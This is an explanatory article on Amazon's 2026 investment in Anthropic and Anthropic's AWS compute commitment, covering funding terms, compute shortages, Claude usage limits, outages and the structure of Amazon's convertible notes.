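# Amazon's investment of up to $25 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic's $100 billion AWS commitment (April 2026)

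## Amazon and Anthropic before April 2026, and what they announced

On April 20, 2026, Amazon and the artificial intelligence company Anthropic announced an extension of their partnership. Amazon would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more later. Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, storage and software. Since 2023, Amazon had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and AWS had become Anthropic's main supplier of computing power.

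### The two companies

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, develops Claude, a large language model, which is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write, and produce computer code. Individuals use Claude through free and paid accounts, and businesses build it into their own products. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, founded the company with five others. Both had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Day and Metz, *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings*, 2024). Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*,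 2026).

AWS opened in 2006. Its sales reached $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39.3% more than a year earlier, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Most AWS customers pay for what they use, though they can also contract for a fixed quantity over a set term. AWS also runs Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic therefore buys computing power from AWS and also supplies it with models that AWS customers want.

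### Computing power, and why AI companies rent it

Anthropic needs computing power, which the industry calls compute, to train models and to run them. In training, chips process an enormous body of text and gradually adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts that text well. Further rounds train it to follow instructions and solve problems. A large training run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips need to sit close together on a fast network because they constantly exchange results. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but requests arrive continuously, and the total grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

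AWS offers customers both Nvidia's chips and its own. In 2023 Amazon presented Trainium as its chip for training and Inferentia as its chip for inference. That distinction has since weakened. By April 2026 Amazon wrote that Bedrock ran most of its inference on Trainium, and neither company mentioned Inferentia when announcing the new deal.

Companies usually state AI capacity at this scale in gigawatts, meaning the electrical power that the data centers can draw. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that Anthropic rents from Elon Musk's xAI, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That is somewhat under 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the site's other equipment. Five gigawatts would power about seventeen such sites. The unit is convenient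 because power is often the hardest thing for a builder to get, and a site keeps its power supply when the owner replaces the chips. But it is a poor measure of computing because newer chips generally do more work per watt, so a gigawatt of one generation of Trainium provides a different amount of compute from a gigawatt of the next.

Anthropic rents computing capacity instead of building all of it itself, mostly because of the money. Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. AI data centers take the largest part of this, though it also covers robots and satellites. D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon ran a free cash flow deficit of $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, with an operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3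 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A company of that size cannot fund construction on Amazon's scale from its own income. Building would also take years, because of the time needed for land, grid connections and construction, while a cloud company may already have a site under construction. Renting lets Anthropic pay as it uses the machines, while the cloud company raises the capital and carries the buildings on its books.

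Renting computing capacity at this scale gives Anthropic little flexibility, because a supplier that builds for one customer wants assurance that the customer will still be paying when the buildings are ready. Anthropic has therefore promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276.2 billion, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity, according to its share-offering documents (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Rijo puts Anthropic's compute commitments of every kind at $895.4 billion. The companies call AWS Anthropic's "primary" provider, but it is one of several large suppliers.

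### The investments of 2023 to 2025

Anthropic had been an AWS customer since 2021, and Claude became available on Bedrock in April 2023, five months before Amazon first invested in the company. That order matters a little for later arguments about who was paying whom, although the scale of the early commercial relationship looks small now.

On September 25, 2023, Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic, of up to $4 billion for a minority stake. In the same announcement, Anthropic named AWS its primary cloud provider for "mission critical workloads" and agreed to train and run future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. It also made a long-term commitment to offer those models to AWS customers through Bedrock, with early access to some features for customizing them. Fortune's *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* (2023) described an exchange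 in which Anthropic would move most of its software into Amazon's data centers and get computing power and cash to help with the cost of AI.

Even then, the two companies described the deal differently. Amazon wrote that Anthropic planned to run the majority of its workloads on AWS. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* contains no such statement, and Anthropic added that it would use Amazon's chips "in addition to existing solutions". Anthropic also said that its governance would not change and that a body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would continue to guide the company.

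Amazon paid $1.25 billion of the $4 billion at the start and the remaining $2.75 billion on March 27, 2024, when it declared the investment complete. On November 22, 2024, Amazon promised a further $4 billion, which would bring its total to $8 billion, and Anthropic said that Amazon would remain a minority investor. Anthropic also named AWS its "primary cloud and training partner"; in 2023, AWS had been only its primary cloud provider. Anthropic said its engineers were working with Annapurna Labs, the Amazon unit that designs Trainium, on future chips and the low-level software that runs them. In 2025 the collaboration produced Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips on which Anthropic trains and runs Claude.

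The $8 billion took a good deal longer to arrive than the headlines of November 2024 implied. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 give the actual payments:

| Period | Amazon's payments to Anthropic | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 to fourth quarter of 2024 | $5.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.3 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $8.0 billion |

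Since the first $4 billion was complete by March 2024, only about $1.3 billion of the second $4 billion can have reached Anthropic by the end of that year. The rest came in two installments during 2025, the last at least ten months after the announcement. Amazon made all these payments by buying convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares under set conditions. Parts of the notes had become nonvoting preferred stock by the end of 2025. Given this record, a reader in April 2026 had some reason to treat "up to $20 billion in the future" as a schedule with missing details rather than as money on its way.

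### The announcements of April 20, 2026

Each company published its own statement. The statements give the same main sums and identical quotations from Dario Amodei and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, but omit different details.

| Item | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Investment now | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Investment later | Up to $20 billion, "tied to certain commercial milestones" | Up to $20 billion "in the future", with no condition |
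| Anthropic's spending | More than $100 billion over ten years on AWS technologies | The same |
| Capacity | Up to 5 gigawatts | Up to 5 gigawatts of "new" capacity |
| Timing | "Significant" Trainium3 capacity in 2026 | "Meaningful" compute within three months; nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 by the end of 2026 |
| Chips | Trainium2, 3 and 4, the ability to buy later generations, and tens of millions of Graviton cores | Graviton and Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option on later generations |
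| Claude Platform | Access through an existing AWS account | The same, but "coming soon" |
| Outside the United States | More inference in Asia and Europe | The same |

In the table, Graviton is Amazon's general-purpose processor, which handles the ordinary computing around AI work. Claude Platform is Anthropic's own service for developers, and under the deal AWS customers would use it through their existing AWS account, access controls and bill. It is a different product from Claude on Bedrock, which more than 100,000 customers were using by then. Anthropic's post did not at first make clear when the platform would open on AWS, and the company amended it on April 21 to say that the platform was still to come.

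The two announcements differ most on the $20 billion. Anthropic said in its post that more money might follow, but not what it depended on. Amazon disclosed that it depended on "certain commercial milestones", which could mean many things, such as revenue, sales of Claude through AWS, chips delivered or money spent. Kachwala (2026) could only repeat the phrase in *Amazon to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic*, a Reuters report published that day. The $25 billion in the headline combines a firm payment with a conditional maximum, and neither company used that total in its own statement.

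Anthropic headed its post with "up to 5 gigawatts of new compute" and used "new" again in describing the commitment, while Amazon wrote only that Anthropic would secure up to 5 gigawatts. Anthropic was already running Claude on more than one million Trainium2 chips, and if the 5 gigawatts include those chips, it gains less than the full amount. Neither announcement makes clear whether they do, though Anthropic's is more explicit and nothing in Amazon's contradicts it.

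The companies also described the link between Amazon's investment and Anthropic's AWS spending differently. Amazon introduced its investment with the word "Separately", after several paragraphs on the cloud agreement. Anthropic wrote that "today's agreement" expanded the collaboration in three ways, and listed the investment third, after the infrastructure and the Claude Platform. The wording of press statements does not establish the deal's legal structure, but the difference is relevant because critics of such deals ask whether the investment and the spending are one bargain or two.

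The $100 billion is a minimum and the 5 gigawatts is a maximum, so dividing one by the other does not give a reliable price. Over ten years, the two figures would imply about $2 billion per gigawatt per year. According to Augment, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for the 300 megawatts of Colossus 1, or about $50 billion per gigawatt per year. Different chips and a premium for quick delivery could explain part of this twenty-five-fold gap, but hardly all of it. The $100 billion probably would not cover the full 5 gigawatts for ten years, and Anthropic would owe a good deal more if it took all of that capacity.

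Amazon also hedged on capacity in the legal notice at the end of its statement. Companies attach such notices to most announcements of this kind, and Amazon did so in 2023 and 2024. The 2026 version adds "the effect of conditions", compute capacities and the delivery timing of Trainium chips to the list of things that might differ from Amazon's expectations.

For six months, the public had little information beyond these two texts. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. By November 17 it had amended the filing three times (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The original filing came with 33 exhibits, including financing agreements with AWS. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo,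 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed in the exhibits that Amazon's later payments depend on computing capacity, but blacked out the amounts. The filing also replaced "more than $100 billion" with a firmer figure of at least $110 billion through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

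## Why Anthropic needed more computing power

Anthropic made its ten-year commitment to AWS while it was short of computing power. Use of Claude roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but the company had arranged capacity for much slower growth. By April 20, it had been limiting subscribers' use at peak hours for almost a month.

### How fast demand grew

Between financial reports, Anthropic gives its sales as run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue projected over a full year. A company that took in $2.5 billion last month has a run rate of $30 billion, regardless of what it earned in the previous eleven months. The measure suits a company growing this fast because a twelve-month total would be badly out of date, but it can overstate annual sales if it is based on an unusually good month.

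The figures through May 2026 in the table below come from Anthropic's own statements, as listed in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The last two figures come from Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*.

| Date | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About $1 billion |
| September 2, 2025 | Over $5 billion |
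| End of 2025 | About $9 billion |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion |
| March 2026 | $19 billion |
| April 6, 2026 | Over $30 billion |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion |
| July 2026 | $65 billion (Sacra) |
| End of October 2026 | $80 billion (Sacra's estimate) |

Quarterly revenue, which Anthropic did not publish until its share offering, is consistent with these run rates. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Those figures equal annual rates of about $19 billion, $46 billion and $68 billion, so the run rate reflected sustained revenue rather than a few unusually strong weeks. Rijo noted that Anthropic left its run rate for October 31 blank in the prospectus of November 2.

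Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, disputed the run rate on other grounds. In an internal memo of April 12, she accused Anthropic of using accounting methods that overstated its revenue, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). Disputes like this are often about sales through cloud platforms, where a company can book either the customer's whole payment or only its own share. The quarterly figures can't settle such a dispute because they follow the same accounting. The choice of method hardly affects an estimate of how much computing Anthropic needed, and if anything the customer's whole payment is the better guide.

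Anthropic grew much faster than it had planned for. Dario Amodei told a developer conference on May 6 that the company had tried to plan for tenfold growth in a year but had seen an 80-fold annual pace in the first quarter. "That is the reason we have had difficulties with compute," he said, as VentureBeat reported. An 80-fold annual pace means that revenue and usage roughly tripled in the quarter, whereas tenfold annual growth would have meant a rise of about 78%. If the plan started from the $9 billion run rate of late 2025, it implied a run rate of about $16 billion at the end of March. The actual figure was between $27 billion and $30 billion, and much of the gap opened within a few weeks in March and early April.

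### Why more revenue means more inference

Most of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Sacra puts usage-based sales at 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, with subscriptions making up the rest. At a fixed price per token, three times the revenue means three times the tokens, and each token requires computation. More efficient software reduces the computation per token, but price cuts mean Anthropic does more computation for each dollar it earns. The company estimated that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

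The kind of work people gave Claude also changed. Answering a chatbot question usually takes one run of the model, but fixing a bug with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes many, as the agent reads files, edits them, runs tests and checks the result. Usage can grow a great deal without any new users. Claude Code launched publicly in mid-2025 and had a run rate of more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. When Anthropic (2026) announced a chip deal with Google and Broadcom on April 6, it wrote that the number of businesses spending over $1 million a year on Claude had doubled in less than two months, to more than 1,000. Demand for Claude Code and for Cowork, a similar agent for office work, surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

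Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price, $20 for Pro and $100 or $200 for Max, however heavily they use Claude within the limits. Heavier use by subscribers, and any use by free users, adds to Anthropic's computing load without raising its revenue. Consumer demand can therefore grow faster than revenue, and usage limits are Anthropic's main tool for restraining that demand.

Anthropic also could not use all its chips to serve customers. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* pointed out that training the next model uses the same supply of compute. A company that serves today's users at the expense of training risks having a weaker model to sell later.

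### Limits and outages in March and April

Anthropic limits how much subscribers can use Claude in each five-hour session and each week. From March 13 to March 28, 2026, it doubled the five-hour allowance for Free, Pro, Max and Team users except between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) presented this as a limited-time offer. The offer also gave users a reason to move their work out of those weekday hours, when the American morning overlaps with the European afternoon.

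Before the offer ended, Anthropic tightened the limits in those same peak hours. Users noticed around March 23, when some saw their usage meters jump from 52% to 91% within minutes, according to the *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*. The company gave no explanation until March 26, when Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, wrote on X that free, Pro and Max users would now use up their session allowance faster at peak times. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported his estimate that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before, with Pro subscribers affected most and users on the largest Max plan much less, at about 2%. The weekly caps stayed the same. Anthropic was mostly trying to push use into quieter hours, as one would expect if it had enough machines for the average load but too few for the peak.

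Axios reported that Anthropic responded to the strain on its computing capacity by changing its enterprise pricing to charge the heaviest users more.

Claude's outage record was also poor. On March 31, Anthropic's status page (Anthropic, 2026) listed uptime over the previous 90 days as 98.89% for Claude's website and 99.04% for the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Those figures amount to about 24 and 21 hours of lost service. The API's uptime was about 99.05% for the 90 days to late April, a level that Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) described as substandard for enterprise services.

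These numbers are weaker evidence of a chip shortage than the peak-hour limits, which Anthropic imposed deliberately. In *Claude AI April 2026 Reliability*, the developer 정상록 (2026) reviewed the status page for April 1 to 16 and found incidents on 11 of the 16 days. Six of the incidents were login failures. Overload can cause such failures, but so can a bad software update, and the count does not separate the two.

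In its April 20 post announcing the Amazon deal, Anthropic wrote that growth at this pace put "an inevitable strain on our infrastructure". It said consumer growth in particular had harmed reliability and performance for free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours. It did not list Enterprise customers among those affected, although the API that many businesses depend on had lost nearly as many hours as the website.

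### OpenAI's criticism and the case for caution

OpenAI had been using the shortage against Anthropic for more than a week. In a memo to investors reported around April 10, OpenAI estimated that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and Anthropic had 1.4, according to Quartz. The following week, GeekWire reports, OpenAI said Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by failing to secure enough computing power, which left it on a "meaningfully smaller curve".

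Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to say this, and the figure for Anthropic was OpenAI's own estimate. Even if that estimate was accurate, Anthropic was only about a quarter behind in 2025, and the claim about the "curve" concerned capacity that OpenAI had not yet built. Some of that capacity was already delayed. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* reported that OpenAI was pausing its Stargate data center project in Britain because of energy costs and regulation. But OpenAI was right that Anthropic did not have enough compute, and Amodei said so three weeks later.

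Whether this was a misstep depends on what Anthropic could reasonably have ordered in 2025. It would have had to commit to large amounts of capacity months or years before knowing whether customers would use it, and to pay for it even if they didn't. Its 2025 revenue was only $4.6 billion. In December 2025, Amodei told a reporter, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center," explaining that revenue shows up in black on an income statement and a data center in red (Fortune, 2026).

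The shortage was expensive for Anthropic. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter. It said this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, but it has not disclosed the size of the premium. Revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Nobody outside the company can know how many sales it lost in the spring because customers hit limits or outages.

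Still, Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, when the shortage was near its worst. The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit even after paying for the short-term compute. Buying too much compute by an equally large margin would have been much harder to survive for a company with $4.6 billion of annual revenue.

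There was also little time to correct the plan. On February 12 the run rate was $14 billion, ahead of the roughly $12 billion that tenfold annual growth would have produced, but not by enough to cause alarm. By late March the gap was unmistakable, but even a supplier with machines nearly ready would have needed weeks to deliver them. OpenAI's criticism therefore describes the result fairly but is less convincing as a judgment of the decision. Perhaps a better criticism is that Anthropic could have paid for some flexibility in 2025, such as options on capacity, but ended up buying capacity at short notice instead.

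Anthropic has since become much less cautious. According to Sacra, by November it had $69.8 billion of compute and other commitments due within twelve months, but only $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. Most customers pay as they go and can leave, so Anthropic would still owe the money if demand slowed, a risk that *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasized.

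### What the Amazon deal added to the others

The Amazon deal was one of several large capacity agreements Anthropic made within about a year. The table leaves out Anthropic's expanded use of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, which Anthropic announced in October 2025.

| Announced | Supplier | Size | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Fluidstack | $50 billion of US infrastructure | No date in Anthropic's May 2026 list |
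| November 18, 2025 | Microsoft, with Nvidia | $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud | No date in the same list |
| April 6, 2026 | Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | From 2027 |
| April 20, 2026 | Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | A "meaningful" amount within three months; nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
| May 6, 2026 | SpaceX | Over 300 megawatts, at Colossus 1 | Within the month |

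Most of these sizes and dates come from a list Anthropic published with the SpaceX deal. On April 6 the company had mentioned only "multiple gigawatts" from Google and Broadcom. Broadcom, which helps supply the TPUs, told the Securities and Exchange Commission that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts through it, as CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* reported. Anthropic's use of that capacity depends on its continued commercial performance, according to Tom's Hardware, so Broadcom too was wary of building for demand that might not last.

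The Amazon and Google agreements look similar in total size, but Amazon's capacity would arrive sooner. Google's would start to arrive in 2027, too late to help subscribers who were locked out in April 2026. Amazon promised nearly a gigawatt in 2026. If OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic's 2025 capacity was about right, that would be an increase of roughly 70% in under nine months. Of the agreements in place on April 20, only Amazon's had a stated amount and a 2026 date.

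Even this was not fast enough. Sixteen days later, Anthropic took all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data center owned by SpaceX, which by then also owned Elon Musk's xAI. Fortune (2026) called it an unlikely partnership with an industry rival, forced by the strain on Anthropic's infrastructure. The site offered less than a third of the capacity Amazon had promised for 2026, but its chips were already running. Between May and October, Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It also secured smaller amounts of capacity, including 133 megawatts in Norway listed by Forkast.

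### Whether the shortage eased

Anthropic loosened its usage limits on the day it announced the Colossus 1 deal. It doubled the five-hour limits in Claude Code for Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise customers, ended the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code for Pro and Max, and let developers send far more requests to its Opus models through the API. The five-hour caps stayed in place at the higher level, according to Anthropic's notice, although Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that the company would "lift" them. In the notice, Anthropic did not mention free accounts, which the March restriction had covered.

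Reliability took longer to improve. Anthropic's status page for June 10 and Anthropic's page for August 26 allow a comparison with the end of March:

| 90 days to | Claude's website | API | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2026 | 98.89% | 99.04% | 99.27% |
| June 10, 2026 | 98.82% | 99.17% | 99.02% |
| August 26, 2026 | 99.36% | 99.46% | 99.38% |

The June figures start in mid-March, so they include the worst weeks. The August figures start at the end of May, after Colossus 1 was due to come into use. Between the two sets of figures, lost time on the website fell from 25 hours to about 14, but the August figures still show the API down for nearly 12 hours in three months.

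By monthly incident counts, the turn came later, in August. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), which draws on the status page, lists 49 incidents in April, 54 in July, 26 in August, 13 in September and 13 in the first three and a half weeks of October. The number of hours with an incident open did not follow this trend. It was 38 in August and 165 in that part of October, because the measure counts an hour of a small fault the same as an hour of a complete outage, and small faults can stay open for days. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) lists only 9 hours in October for Claude's website alone.

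The service became steadier while usage was still growing, which suggests that capacity was catching up. Slower growth probably helped. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, about a third of the second quarter's rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown mainly to stronger competition and customers' disappointment with some of Anthropic's models. If he is right, the pressure on capacity eased partly because customers went elsewhere for reasons that had little to do with compute.

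Anthropic was still paying the premium for short-term capacity when it amended its prospectus on November 2, after the worst of the outages had ended. A few days earlier, Mowshowitz had put its commitments at roughly $800 billion and concluded that it would need more. According to Nolan, the company plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term supply, much of it from dedicated data centers that it calls Anthropic Direct, as those come online.

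## How Amazon's investment is structured and released

By the end of June 2026, Amazon had paid Anthropic $10 billion of the $25 billion maximum announced in April. It does not appear to have paid any more before November 20, when Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of its initial public offering, priced at $83 a share. Anthropic can draw up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as it reaches certain levels of computing capacity.

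The amounts paid in this table come from Amazon's quarterly report for the period to June 30, as EconoTimes summarized it:

| Period | What Amazon bought | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Convertible notes | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Series G nonvoting preferred stock | $5 billion | $13 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Series H nonvoting preferred stock | $5 billion | $18 billion |
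| Not yet drawn | Shares or notes, depending on the date and on Amazon's ownership | Up to $15 billion | Up to $33 billion |

Amazon counted its $5 billion Series H purchase toward the $20 billion in conditional funding it had promised for later, so $15 billion is left. A quarter of the conditional money therefore arrived within about ten weeks. That was quick compared with the $4 billion Amazon promised in November 2024, which took about a year to arrive in full.

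### The prices Amazon paid in 2026

Amazon's first $5 billion in April 2026 bought nonvoting preferred stock from Series G, the funding round that raised $30 billion for Anthropic in February. This stock ranks ahead of common stock in some payouts but carries no vote on ordinary company matters. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that the purchase valued Anthropic at $350 billion, not counting the new money.

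The share of a company that an investment buys is the investment divided by the company's value, including the new money. The February investors had added $30 billion to the same $350 billion valuation, making Anthropic worth $380 billion, and Amazon's $5 billion is 1.3% of that. Including the money that Google and Amazon put into the series in March and April raises the total to $395 billion, but the share still rounds to 1.3%.

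Amazon's second $5 billion went into Series H, which Anthropic announced on May 28. The round raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation after raising $65 billion*. That valuation includes the new money, so Amazon's second payment bought about 0.5% of Anthropic. The table compares the two purchases with the offers other investors were reportedly making in April, and with the $1.5 trillion IPO valuation that Lichtenberg (2026) cites in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

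| Valuation | Share of Anthropic that $5 billion buys |
|---|---|
| $380 billion (Series G, Amazon's April purchase) | 1.3% |
| $800 billion (other investors' reported offers in April) | 0.6% |
| $965 billion (Series H, Amazon's second purchase) | 0.5% |
| $1.5 trillion (IPO) | 0.3% |

These percentages apply only at the moment of purchase. Series H alone reduced every earlier holder's share by about 7%, which would have cut Amazon's 1.3% to 1.2%.

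Bloomberg Law took the April price as a sign that Amazon had negotiated better terms than other recent investors. At the $800 billion valuation that others were reportedly offering, Amazon's money would have bought about half as much stock, so the discount was worth roughly $5 billion. Those offers were probably serious, since investors paid an even higher price five weeks later, though an investor can withdraw an offer after examining the books.

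Google also got the older price. Under an agreement signed in March, it had bought about $10 billion of the same preferred stock, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic may have agreed to the February price with both suppliers while that price was still current. It may also have accepted a low price from Amazon in April because it badly needed capacity that year and Amazon could deliver it. Both explanations could be true, and the public terms don't show how much each mattered.

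### What releases the remaining $15 billion

The "commercial milestones" that Amazon mentioned in April are targets for computing capacity, not sales. Citing the S-1, Zinner explains that each further $5 billion becomes available when Anthropic meets a compute-capacity milestone under its commercial agreements with Amazon.

Reaching a milestone makes $5 billion available for Anthropic to draw, but does not trigger an automatic payment. Amazon has to wait for Anthropic to draw the money before it can buy more stock. Anthropic cannot draw it before the milestone is met, even if it is short of cash.

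Rijo reported that Anthropic blacked out the capacity units each milestone requires, along with several conversion prices. SEC rules allow a company to omit details that it treats as private or confidential and that are not material. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand out of the $141 billion it had ever raised. Compared with that sum, the undrawn Amazon money is useful but hardly decisive, so even the trigger for $15 billion may not be material.

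It is hard to tell which company controls the timing without knowing what the milestones measure. If they measure capacity that Amazon has delivered, a construction delay at Amazon would hold up both the chips and the money. If they measure capacity that Anthropic has ordered, Anthropic could get the money sooner by ordering more. Rijo wrote that the suppliers' financing depends partly on how many chips arrive, which suggests delivery, but he was summarizing several suppliers' terms in one sentence.

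It is also unclear whether the Series H purchase followed a milestone. Amazon agreed to it within six weeks of the April announcement, when Anthropic was still expecting its first "meaningful" new capacity within three months. The first milestone may have been easy to meet, or Amazon may have wanted to take part in the round and simply deducted its purchase from the $20 billion.

The milestones link part of Amazon's investment to the cloud agreement. Amazon has to provide the remaining $15 billion only if Anthropic's capacity under the commercial agreements reaches the required levels. It paid the first $5 billion at the start, with no such published condition.

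### Whether Anthropic has drawn more since June

All the evidence suggests that there has been no further draw. *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* (Liverance, 2026) still put Amazon's total at $18 billion on November 18, after Amazon had published its third-quarter report. Lichtenberg gave "about $18 billion" the next day, using Anthropic's final prospectus. Both figures are rounded, but rounding would not hide a further draw, which would have raised the total to $23 billion. A draw after the IPO would not yet appear in either company's accounts.

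Anthropic may not have reached the next milestone, or it may have reached one and not taken the money. It had little immediate need for more cash. The IPO raised $81.3 billion before the underwriters bought extra shares, and Anthropic sold another $26 billion of stock to seven suppliers at the same time. However, its minimum spending at AWS alone averages about $11 billion a year, so each $5 billion installment would cover less than six months of it.

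### The 12% cap and the notes that could not convert

Most of Amazon's ownership comes from the $8 billion it invested before 2026 in convertible notes, which turn into shares at a fixed price regardless of the shares' current value. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. At $5.05, $1 million of notes becomes about 198,000 shares, worth $16.4 million at the IPO price. At $2.09, it becomes about 478,000 shares, worth $39.7 million.

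By comparison, the 2026 purchases added few shares. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the Series H price as $58.90 a share, adjusted for the ten-for-one stock split in September. At that price, $5 billion buys about 85 million shares, while Amazon's notes at the end of September could convert into 1.84 billion.

Amazon told Fortune (2026) that more of its older notes became preferred stock in early 2026, in connection with the Series G round. But about $6.2 billion of the original $8 billion did not convert, because conversion would have taken Amazon over the agreements' limit of 12% of Anthropic. Those notes remained interest-free loans.

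Amazon can waive the cap on its own, so it applies only as long as Amazon wants it to. A large investor might want such a limit for accounting or regulatory reasons, or to reassure a company concerned about its independence. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon chose to keep the cap in place for the IPO.

The IPO nevertheless allowed Amazon to convert a few more notes. Amazon held 1.94 billion shares after the offering, and converting all its remaining notes would bring that to about 3.48 billion. The remaining notes therefore represent about 1.54 billion shares, roughly 300 million fewer than in September, so notes for about 300 million shares must have converted at the IPO. Depending on which notes converted, they accounted for roughly $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion of the $6.2 billion in principal, which would leave about $4.7 billion to $5.6 billion outstanding.

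Amazon's 12% cap is probably calculated from a larger total than the shares now outstanding, since Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the IPO. Before converting any notes at the IPO, Amazon was already entitled to about 1.64 billion shares for its preferred stock. That is more than 12% of the roughly 13 billion shares outstanding, so a cap based on that total would have prevented Amazon from converting any notes.

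A broader count would include shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' stock awards and the shares that Amazon's notes would convert into. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion shares, and Amazon's holding would be 10.7% of those. If Amazon converted exactly as much as the cap allowed, the cap was based on a total of about 16.2 billion shares, which is between the two counts.

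The late changes to the offering fit this explanation. In its November 17 filing, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares, and Liverance used that filing to put Amazon's expected holding at 1.92 billion shares. Anthropic then enlarged the offering to 980 million shares, and Amazon's holding rose to 1.94 billion. A percentage cap would have this effect, because selling more shares to other investors leaves Amazon room to convert more notes. Future share sales by Anthropic should also make room for conversions. Amazon could do so too by selling some of its own shares, although Liverance reports that Amazon intends to hold them.

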